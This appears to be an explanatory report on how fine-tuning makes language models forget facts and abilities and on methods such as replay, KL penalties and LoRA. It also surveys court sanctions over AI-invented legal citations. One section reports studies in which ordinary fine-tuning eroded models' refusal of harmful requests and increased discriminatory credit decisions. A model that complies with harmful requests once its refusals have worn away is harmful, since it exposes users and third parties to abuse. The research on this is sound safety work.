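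The new answers can also affect how the model forgets. The temporary collapse in Palit and colleagues' small model occurred when the new facts overlapped with only one of the two groups of invented people. When the new facts overlapped with both, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily instead.

### Similar wording or similar meaning?

"Bergadena" is spelled like a real city, and the model also treats it as a city, so the experiment can't show which kind of resemblance causes the errors. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to reason about invented people, and compared training on people it had already learned about with training on people new to it. Then they tested it on variations of the same tasks.

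Training on unknown people lowered performance by 16.6% on variations with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variations with the same meaning but different wording. Errors therefore spread mainly through shared wording, at least in these tasks.

The study also found that a small amount of new material can greatly reduce accuracy if the training set contains nothing else on the subject. The researchers replaced some of the training facts of one type, such as people's universities, with ones the model didn't know. Accuracy fell slowly at first if the remaining known facts of that type stayed in the set, but much faster if the researchers removed them.

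Researchers disagree about which part of the network is responsible. Dang and colleagues found that new facts reduced the model's attention to the name in the question. Limiting changes to the attention mechanism's output reduced errors on the type of fact that was new. But in *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that attention stayed stable in a much smaller model while its knowledge of people it had learned about earlier collapsed. They reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention. They attribute it to the feed-forward layers, which play a large part in storing facts.

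The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues give some support to the second view. When they trained only the feed-forward layers of the smallest model, it learned the new facts and forgot as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones.

### Learning new facts with less damage

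Training only the attention layers suits a developer who wants to teach a model a format or style and does not need it to learn the facts in the examples. In the larger models, though, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the four sets of weights in the attention mechanism.

Self-distillation uses a KL penalty to keep a model close to a frozen copy of itself, but also lets it learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze the copy after one pass through the known facts, then trained the model on known and unknown facts together. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

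They compared this with methods that restrict the weights. Weight decay keeps all weights small. A distance penalty keeps them near their earlier values, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but protects the weights that seem most important for known facts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact set of changes to add to them. The results for the smallest model, with the best setting tried for each method, were:

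| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new ones. According to the associative-memory theory, this is because limiting changes to the weights restricts harmful and harmless changes alike, whereas self-distillation acts directly on the scores that determine whether the model answers Italy or Greece. The self-distillation penalty worked almost as well when it covered only the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy gave the highest probability at each step, but it didn't help when it covered 76 random tokens.

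Keeping successive weight changes apart doesn't seem to help much either. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one at a time, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. Pushing each low-rank update away from the earlier ones barely changed accuracy on earlier facts, which was 46.7% with this method and 44.4% without it.

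The wording of the training examples made a much larger difference. The model answered 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly when each fact was taught by repeating the same statement, compared with 46% when each fact had 24 varied examples. Repetition also changed the weights more, which may account for part of the gap. When the model got every question about an earlier fact wrong, 69% of its answers gave the newest fact instead. The model still gave the earlier statements a higher probability than it had before learning them, so the later training hadn't erased every trace of them.

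Other forms of self-distillation have had mixed results. *MixSD* (2026) taught invented facts to three Qwen3 models and measured the effect on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Ordinary SFT cut the average score of the 4-billion-weight model from 82.6% to 43.2%. When the model instead trained on its own answers, guided by a copy that could see the new fact, it scored 60.6%. But the same method left the smallest model at 5.1%, even lower than the 14.3% after SFT. The paper's own method builds each training answer by switching at random between a copy that sees the fact and one that doesn't. At one setting it kept the 4-billion-weight model at 77.5%, but the model learned 89% of the new facts instead of all of them.

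### From short questions to professional use

Most of this evidence comes from small models and questions that can be answered in a few words. Kaplan and colleagues tested no models with more than 8 billion weights, and none of the models wrote out its reasoning. Dang and colleagues checked their main findings on a model with 32 billion weights, which is still small compared with the leading commercial models.

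Some evidence comes from more ordinary training. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 general instructions and answers, in which facts appeared only in passing. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run. With self-distillation, it ended 1.7 points below that level. Both methods produced answers to instructions of about the same quality. The test had only 229 factual questions, so the 5.7-point gap between the methods amounts to 13 questions.

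In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers, including biographies. They rewrote the training answers to keep only claims that the base model could recall consistently. This reduced false statements and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

None of these experiments used legal cases or companies, so applying them to law and audit firms is an inference. Many case names share surnames or public bodies, and many company names share words such as "First", "National" and "Holdings". If similar names interfere as similar places do, a model fine-tuned on thousands of new cases could start making mistakes about older ones, especially those it was already less reliable on. For example, after training on the invented case *Midland Freight v. Harris*, decided by an Ohio court, it might name Ohio for a real case with a similar name from another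 state. A lawyer who searched for the real case would find it, and would notice the mistake only if they also checked the court.

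## Fine-tuning a model for professional use without losing what it could do

A firm that fine-tunes a model can limit the damage in several ways. Most are meant to steer training towards weights that suit both the old abilities and the new task, like (1, −1.33) in the two-weight model.

### Mixing in old material

The simplest protection is replay, which means adding old training material to the new examples. Firms rarely have a model's original training data, because most developers don't publish it. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used random text from a public web collection instead. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on five writing tasks, such as headlines and simplified text, with 1,000 examples for each. In some runs they also added a KL penalty to the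 loss:

loss on new examples + β · KL(new‖old)

Here "old" is the model before fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. These are the average results, with three web passages per training example wherever they used replay:

| Training method | Points lost on six general benchmarks | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| LoRA with replay | 4.6 | 2.5 |
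| LoRA with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| LoRA with replay and the weak penalty | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| LoRA with replay and a stronger penalty (β = 0.01) | −0.1 | 1.7 |

(The paper prints a gain of 2.7 for replay alone, but its figures for the four model sizes average 2.5.)

Replay with the weak penalty cut forgetting more than sevenfold, and the models learned the new tasks just as well. The stronger penalty eliminated forgetting but reduced the gain by about a third. Replaying three web passages per example quadruples the computing needed. Replaying one passage only doubles it, and with the weak penalty the models then lost 2.8 points.

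Without protection against forgetting, the largest model lost the most, 20.9 points, and scored slightly lower than the smallest model had before fine-tuning. However, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that larger models forgot less when developers continued pretraining them on a large specialist dataset.

### Protecting weights and directions

With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the loss becomes:

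loss on new examples + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

θ*_i is the value of weight i before fine-tuning, and θ_i is its current value. F_i estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to that weight, and λ sets the overall strength. In the two-weight model, the old input (1, 0) uses only the first weight, so F is positive for the first weight and zero for the second. Training can therefore move the second weight freely, and it ends with the weights at (1, −1.33).

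EWC's penalty adds up a term for each weight separately, so it misses cases in which changes to two weights cancel out or reinforce each other. Riemer and colleagues show that for small changes, the KL penalty is approximately a similar sum that also includes terms for pairs of weights.

LoRA changes each matrix (table of numbers) of weights W by adding ΔW = BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many. But their product is the same size as W and can change every weight in it. LoRA limits how complex the change can be but doesn't steer it away from old abilities, which is why the models in the first row of the table forgot so much. The advantage for a firm is that LoRA keeps the original weights, so staff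 can switch the change off.

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, restrict training to the directions a model uses least. They split each table of weights into directions, ranked by how strongly the table amplifies them, and protect the strongest. Before each training step, the software removes part of the gradient G:

G − U Uᵀ G V Vᵀ

U contains the protected output directions and V contains the protected input directions. In the two-weight model, this removes any change to the first weight, so training again reaches (1, −1.33).

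The researchers compared methods by training T5-Large, an older and fairly small model, on 15 text tasks one after another and then testing it on all of them. Average accuracy was 7.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.6% with plain LoRA, 45.1% with EWC, 54.2% with replay and 71.3% with their own method. Training on all 15 tasks at once gave 76.5%.

Their method doesn't protect all of a model's abilities. After Llama 2 7B Chat learned eight tasks in turn, its general knowledge score had risen from 46.6% to 47.7%, but its school mathematics score had fallen from 26.1% to 7.7%. Red Hat (2026), which developed the method and supplies software for it, compares it to writing on the blank part of a whiteboard, "leaving everything else untouched". The mathematics result contradicts that description. The score may have fallen because an ability can depend on directions in the weights that look unimportant.

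### What models tuned for law and finance lost

The most detailed evidence on law comes from *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Thomson Reuters researchers. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train seven open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, on 60,000 examples, half of them legal. They then measured the change in each model's score, relative to its original score.

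The Llama models lost 13.5% on following instructions and 16.6% on still following earlier instructions later in a conversation. The Gemma models lost 11.3% on knowledge and skills, mostly in mathematics and programming. The Qwen models were steadier, but general benchmarks could hide their losses. After legal training, the largest Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a broad knowledge test but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages.

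Citation scores fell by 4.6–8.2% in all three model families, and fell more in smaller models. The models still cited sources about as often and in the right format, but they more often cited the wrong one.

When Thede and colleagues cut the question off the end of a long prompt, the tuned Gemma models attempted an answer 54.9% less often. The researchers count this as a loss, but a lawyer might prefer a model that doesn't try to answer when the question is missing.

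In return, the models gained little on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Of the two largest models, one scored 0.7% lower and the other stayed the same, while most of the others improved by 1–3%. Only Llama 3.1 8B improved much, by 9.6%. Training on preferred and rejected answers raised its score by 15.4% and generally caused much less forgetting.

Replacing the legal examples with general instructions didn't consistently reduce forgetting. Replay succeeded with web text that resembled what the Qwen models had already learned from, whereas general instructions teach a model new example answers.

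Fine-tuning can be especially harmful in financial work. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, trained Mistral 7B on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. Its scores for extracting key points rose from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5, but its scores for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. Given 120 texts that contained no amounts of money, the fine-tuned model invented amounts in 116 of its summaries, while the original model did so in one.

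The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the tuned model's summaries, whatever the source text contained. The model had apparently learned that financial summaries include such figures. Further training on financial questions and calculations didn't solve the problem, and on texts that did contain amounts, it raised the measured rate of invented figures from 69% to 92%. These two rates are less reliable than the result for texts without amounts, because the software used to detect invented figures wrongly flagged some genuine ones in real company filings.

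Other tuned models kept the abilities their developers tested. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a Gemma model trained on German law fell from 71.6% to 71.0% on a general knowledge test. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026), a Qwen model trained on contracts stayed within about one point of its original score on a small part of LegalBench. Severe forgetting is therefore avoidable, but these tests don't measure whether the models became less cautious.

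### Losing the habit of refusing

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a leading model on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples, made it comply with more harmful requests. In *SafeTune* (2026), Seth, Sadhu and colleagues found the same problem in 15 of 16 newer fine-tuned models. After legal training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 52% of harmful requests, down from 80%, and a smaller Llama model's refusal rate fell by 36 percentage points. Mathematics training lowered refusal rates by at most 6 points. When the researchers repeated the legal training with a method designed to preserve refusals, the 8B model refused 94% of harmful requests. Each figure comes from a single run.

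Models that refuse less after fine-tuning may still recognize harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that their hidden states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Client data may make the problem worse. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models fine-tuned on 5,000 customer messages about bookings. The share of harmful requests they clearly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the decline was worst when the messages contained personal data.

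General safety tests can miss the failures that matter most to a firm. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. But on prompts that invited unlawful discrimination, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from an already high 67% to 96%. Judging by the percentages, the discrimination test probably used only about 24 prompts.

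In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used legal and medical ones, and found that tuned models often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. A developer's safety results for the original model are therefore a poor guide to the safety of a tuned copy.

### Testing before and after

A model can score higher on the firm's own task after fine-tuning and still get worse at others. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), training on news summaries improved a model's summaries but raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 points. A firm should run a fixed set of tests for other abilities before and after every model change, including a vendor's update. The test questions must stay out of the training data.

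Suppose a law firm wants better contract summaries. It fine-tunes one copy of a model without protection and another with replay and a KL penalty, then runs six tests of 200 items each. All the figures are invented:

| Test | Largest drop allowed | Original | Unprotected copy | Protected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract summaries without a material error | Must improve | 70% | 88% | 85% |
| Correct percentage calculations | 3 points | 94% | 81% | 93% |
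| Citations that exist and support the claim | 2 points | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Correct answers when the files contain the answer | 3 points | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| "I don't know" when the files don't contain it | 3 points | 84% | 52% | 82% |
| Improper requests refused | 3 points | 96% | 79% | 95% |

The unprotected copy writes the best summaries but fails four of the other five tests. For every 100 questions that the files can't answer, it would answer 48 anyway, compared with 16 for the original. The firm should choose the protected copy and accept slightly weaker summaries. It needs to test models on both answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100% on the unanswerable ones.

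Small drops may be due to chance. The protected copy's 2-point drop in abstention is four questions. Suppose it missed nine questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered five that the original had missed. As a rough rule, the firm should treat a drop as real only if the difference between the two counts is more than twice the square root of their sum. Here the difference is 4 and the threshold is about 7.5. If the unprotected copy lost 70 questions and gained six, the difference would be 64 and the threshold about 17. A small drop can still be real, so the firm should use more questions to test for the errors that would harm it most.

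### When not to fine-tune

If clearer instructions and a few examples in the prompt produce good enough summaries, the firm has no reason to fine-tune the model and risk its other abilities. It also shouldn't fine-tune to add new cases, accounting standards or client facts. Retrieval can supply these with a source that staff can check, and the firm can update them without changing the model's weights.

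Neither Thede and colleagues nor Li and Liu compared their tuned models with a general model that searches documents, so their results don't show which works better. But the largest models gained so little on LegalBench that a firm should try retrieval first. A firm that can't test for lost abilities shouldn't fine-tune a model for general use.

Fine-tuning makes more sense for a narrow, repeated task with results that staff can measure. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's F1 score for finding errors in financial documents from 43% to 54%, and performance on five other sets of financial tasks stayed about the same. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, so at 54% even the tuned model would need a human reviewer.

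A firm can also keep a separate tuned copy for each task. In the eight-task experiment by Nayak and colleagues, separate copies averaged 57.6%, compared with 48.4% for a single model trained with their protection against forgetting. With LoRA, the firm can store one copy of the original model and a small set of changes for each task, and use the unchanged original for everything else.

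## Invented authorities in court: the record, the duties and the penalties

An American lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for the law in it, even if a program wrote the draft. Judges therefore hold the lawyer responsible when the filing cites a case that a language model invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers made their position much worse by defending ChatGPT's invented cases after others had questioned them.

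### How *Mata v. Avianca* unfolded

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

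Steven Schwartz did the research. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, reconstructed what happened next, partly from Schwartz's ChatGPT history. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before and took it for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue for the conclusion he wanted, that bankruptcy paused the time limit. ChatGPT's answer supported that conclusion but named no cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", Castel wrote, "the chatbot complied by making them up."

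Schwartz had no licence to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked the style and read none of the cases. The lawyers then had several chances to correct the mistake:

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca passed their brief to Schwartz without reading it. |
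| 11–12 April | Castel ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying that he was on holiday. |
| 25 April | LoDuca submitted eight purported decisions, six of which ChatGPT had invented. |
| 4 May | Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why the court shouldn't punish him. |
| 25 May | Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. |

Anyone who read the invented opinions could have seen that something was wrong. *Varghese* starts as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline refused to let him board. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as a precedent. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but he didn't tell the court.

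Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. He said the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's brief or his April orders. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court. He fined them and their firm a combined $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the invented opinions.

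### What the database records

At least two similar decisions came before *Mata*. Charlotin lists a fine imposed in Brazil in April 2023 on a lawyer who filed a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Eight days before Castel's order, a Maine court dismissed a complaint from a person without a lawyer after finding two invented cases in that person's filings.

On 10 October 2026 Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data. Earlier totals come from the software developer Willison (2025), from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and from the database itself:

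| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace roughly doubled in early 2026 and then levelled off. The levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers have become more careful, because courts can take months to rule on a filing and Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers has kept rising, from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

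People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers for 587. The split was almost the same a year earlier.

Invented cases are the most common error. The 50 most recent decisions in the database on 8 May 2026 cover two weeks. Charlotin recorded a fabrication in 42 of them, nearly always an invented case, a misrepresented source in 15 and a false quotation in 12. Some decisions involved more than one kind of error. Invented cases are also the easiest errors to find, so the true share of misrepresented sources is probably higher.

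The database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and, with some exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fake cases that nobody noticed, those that a judge silently ignored, and errors in advice letters and contracts that never reached a court. Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, so not all 2,184 decisions imposed a punishment.

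When the total was 719, Social Science Space noted that it was small compared with all litigation, though nobody knows how many invented cases went undetected.

The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth case in October. It includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so its count isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

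### Which lawyers appear in it

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices responsible, 50% were solo practices and 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

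These figures don't prove that small firms make the error more often. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would supply many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careless. To compare rates, a researcher would need to know how many filings each kind of firm makes with AI.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that chatbots were the usual source, both for lawyers and for people representing themselves, and that ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool. But in Vaquill's count of 587 entries involving American lawyers, 466 listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Of the 117 that named one, about half mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. A firm that bans only ChatGPT would therefore remove only part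 of the risk.

### What a signature certifies

The main American rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to civil cases in federal courts. Anyone who signs, files or later defends a document certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion isn't existing law. A lawyer who cites one without looking it up has made no reasonable inquiry. The rule also binds people who represent themselves.

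The degree of fault a judge must find varies. In New York's federal courts, if the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing. After that, the judge can punish an unreasonable mistake. If the judge raises the matter, as in *Mata*, the judge must find bad faith, so Castel had to establish what Schwartz and LoDuca knew and when. Federal courts in Mississippi ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have signed the document, so an honest belief that the cases were real is no defence under Rule 11.

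Courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings. It doesn't depend on Rule 11, but it ordinarily requires bad faith.

The duty of candour in New York's professional conduct rules forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave an earlier one uncorrected. A lawyer who cites an invented case believing it is real hasn't broken this rule, but breaks it by learning the truth and keeping quiet. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where it came from.

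Lawyers must also be competent and supervise the people who work for them. The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory. Under the opinion, managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on the use of generative AI, and the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". That flexibility makes sense for brainstorming or an internal summary, but it gives lawyers little room to check citations in a filing less thoroughly, because Rule 11 makes no exception for a tool that is usually right.

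The English High Court reached a similar result in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), where it considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities were invented, and the solicitor had relied on research by his own client. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's research, must check the results against authoritative sources. They also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not prevented the problem. The court can issue a public rebuke, start contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, refer lawyers to the police. Here it referred the lawyers to their regulators but didn't start contempt proceedings.

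### Invented cases on both sides

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* shows how the duty falls on everyone who signs. Tom Withers, a lawyer, sued the Mississippi city over legal fees. According to the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* of June 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock couldn't find six of the cases cited in three briefs, four in the city's briefs and two in Withers's. Aycock raised the problem herself, even though each side in an adversarial system has a reason to check the other's authorities.

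Each side had an out-of-state lawyer, who drafted its briefs with help from AI, and a local lawyer, whose signature also appeared on them. The local lawyers hadn't reviewed the briefs and didn't know that their colleagues had used AI. Aycock held that all four had broken Rule 11.

Aycock judged the two drafters more harshly. Withers's lawyer said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock didn't believe her. Two months after apologizing at the hearing, the lawyer filed two more documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited invented authorities. The city's lawyer was a partner in a firm whose written policy required staff to verify AI output. Mississippi Free Press (2026) reports that she ignored the policy and tried to avoid the hearing by claiming a scheduling conflict that didn't exist.

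Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two drafters from her district's courts for two years. She fined the drafters $2,500 and $3,500 and each local lawyer $1,000, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. The local lawyers had been careless but honest. Both reported themselves to the Mississippi bar, and one checked every citation her side had filed in the case.

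### From a warning to a suspension

Most penalties are modest. Vaquill found that, of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded an amount to be paid in fines, the other side's costs or both. The median amount was $3,000, and 69 of the amounts were $5,000 or more.

People without lawyers usually get a warning. They were at fault in 28 of the 50 decisions from spring 2026, and Charlotin records no financial penalty against any of them. Lawyers were at fault in 18, and nine of those entries include a sum of money. Legal training is one of the factors judges consider under Rule 11, which helps explain the difference.

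The other factors listed in the *Withers* order include whether the conduct was deliberate, whether it was part of a pattern, how much time and expense it caused, and what it would take to deter others. In practice, a lawyer's behaviour after someone questions a citation can matter as much as the original error. Vaquill's summaries of well-known orders show how:

| Case | What counted against the lawyers | Penalty |
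|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Discovered the problem before a hearing, told no one and then blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days, with the rest on hold during probation |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming and didn't accept responsibility | $2,500 |
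| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Asked to correct the brief without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before that court |

The lawyers in *Lnu* said the invented cases and quotations were just typing errors, according to the law firm Steptoe. The judges in both *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been more candid. In *Couvrette*, the court treated the quiet deletion as a cover-up. If a case doesn't exist, the rule it supposedly established may not exist either, so to correct the error honestly, a lawyer has to find real support for the rule or withdraw it.

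Lawyers give varying excuses for citing invented authorities. In one New York case from April 2026, a lawyer blamed viruses and malware on his computer, and the court fined him $1,500.

Judges can also decide that a lawyer has been punished enough. In August 2026, a federal judge in southern Mississippi declined to add to the sanctions a lawyer had already received in the state's northern district, as Law360's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* reports. The errors in the two cases dated from around the same time, so the lawyer hadn't ignored an earlier punishment. Withers's lawyer, by contrast, made her later errors after a judge had questioned her about the first ones.

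Aycock noted that the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, hasn't adopted a uniform framework for these sanctions. Two lawyers who make the same error can receive quite different penalties, depending on the judge.

### Clients, opponents and courts

Clients can suffer even when they did nothing wrong. Aycock accused neither Withers nor the city of misconduct, but she cancelled the *Withers* trial, which was due to start in March 2026, and her order left both sides without lawyers. In other cases from spring 2026, courts struck out all or part of a brief. A client whose brief is struck out may lose an argument that a real case would have supported.

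The stakes are higher in criminal trials and in cases where parents may lose their children, and Pfefferkorn points out that lawyers have filed invented citations in such cases too. People without lawyers can also face consequences worse than a warning. An Iowa appeals court treated one such person's arguments as abandoned because the filing cited no valid authority for them.

Invented citations also make work for the other side's lawyers, who must search for each missing case. Proving that a case doesn't exist can take longer than finding a real one. Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they couldn't find. Castel's court then ran its own search, and the clerk of a court in another state confirmed that *Varghese* wasn't genuine. Judges told Bloomberg Government that invented citations distract them from the merits of cases.

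Castel also noted the harm to judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote, and to companies falsely accused in those opinions. Invented cases can also end up in later filings by accident. The lawyers' counsel mistakenly included three of the fakes in the table of authorities when filing the first version of a brief that answered Castel's questions about them, then noticed and corrected the error.

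### When the error is in the court's own order

Judges and their staff use the same tools. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricted diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeals court found Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case. The court also found that the order attributed to the law four phrases that don't appear in it, and cited statements by four people who, the court wrote, "may not even exist".

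Two days later the state's lawyers pointed out errors. Wingate's court removed the order from the public record and posted a corrected version with the original date. The court refused the state's request to restore the original order and called the errors "clerical". The corrected version still cited a case that doesn't exist. The appeals court could examine the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later filing.

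Wingate (2025) gave his account in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts, after a senator asked about AI. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "drafting assistant", and the draft reached the public record without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight" and introduced a new review procedure for drafts.

On 22 October 2026 the appeals court cancelled Wingate's later injunction and gave the case to another judge. It imposed no sanction, although a lawyer who replaced a faulty brief without explanation and then called invented people a clerical error could have expected at least a fine. The court didn't decide whether the state law was constitutional, so the teachers who had challenged it had to start again before a new judge, more than a year after the first order.

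Errors can also pass from a lawyer's work into a ruling. In the criminal case *Payne v. State* (May 2026), Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as responsible for invented and misrepresented cases. Georgia's Supreme Court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, cancelled the trial court's order and sent the case back. In April a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because the decision relied on authorities that didn't exist.

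An invented case in a ruling is more dangerous than one in a brief. The opposing side can challenge a brief before the judge relies on it. A ruling takes effect at once, and other lawyers may cite it as law. The losing party may need a costly appeal to correct the error.

### New rules or old duties?

Some courts now want filers to confirm explicitly that their authorities are real. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 amendment to Florida's court rules, No. SC2026-0673, that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

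Pfefferkorn would go further. She suggests that every court could require every lawyer to declare that they understand AI tools can be wrong and have trained their staff, and that every state bar could make training on AI research compulsory. She argues that warnings haven't reached enough lawyers. Dozens of new cases entered the database after the American Bar Association published its opinion, and many lawyers apparently still didn't know that the tools could be wrong. If courts required a declaration, every lawyer would see the warning.

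The argument against new rules is that the existing ones already cover the problem. Rule 11 treats every signature as a certification, and courts have had no difficulty applying it. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI throughout its region but decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a certification requirement on only the firm at fault, for two years.

*Mata* also gives a reason to doubt that certificates change much. LoDuca signed a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the contents of the first filing were true, without having read a single case. The city's lawyer in *Withers* ignored her own firm's written policy. Pfefferkorn concedes that some lawyers would sign her declaration and then file invented cases anyway.

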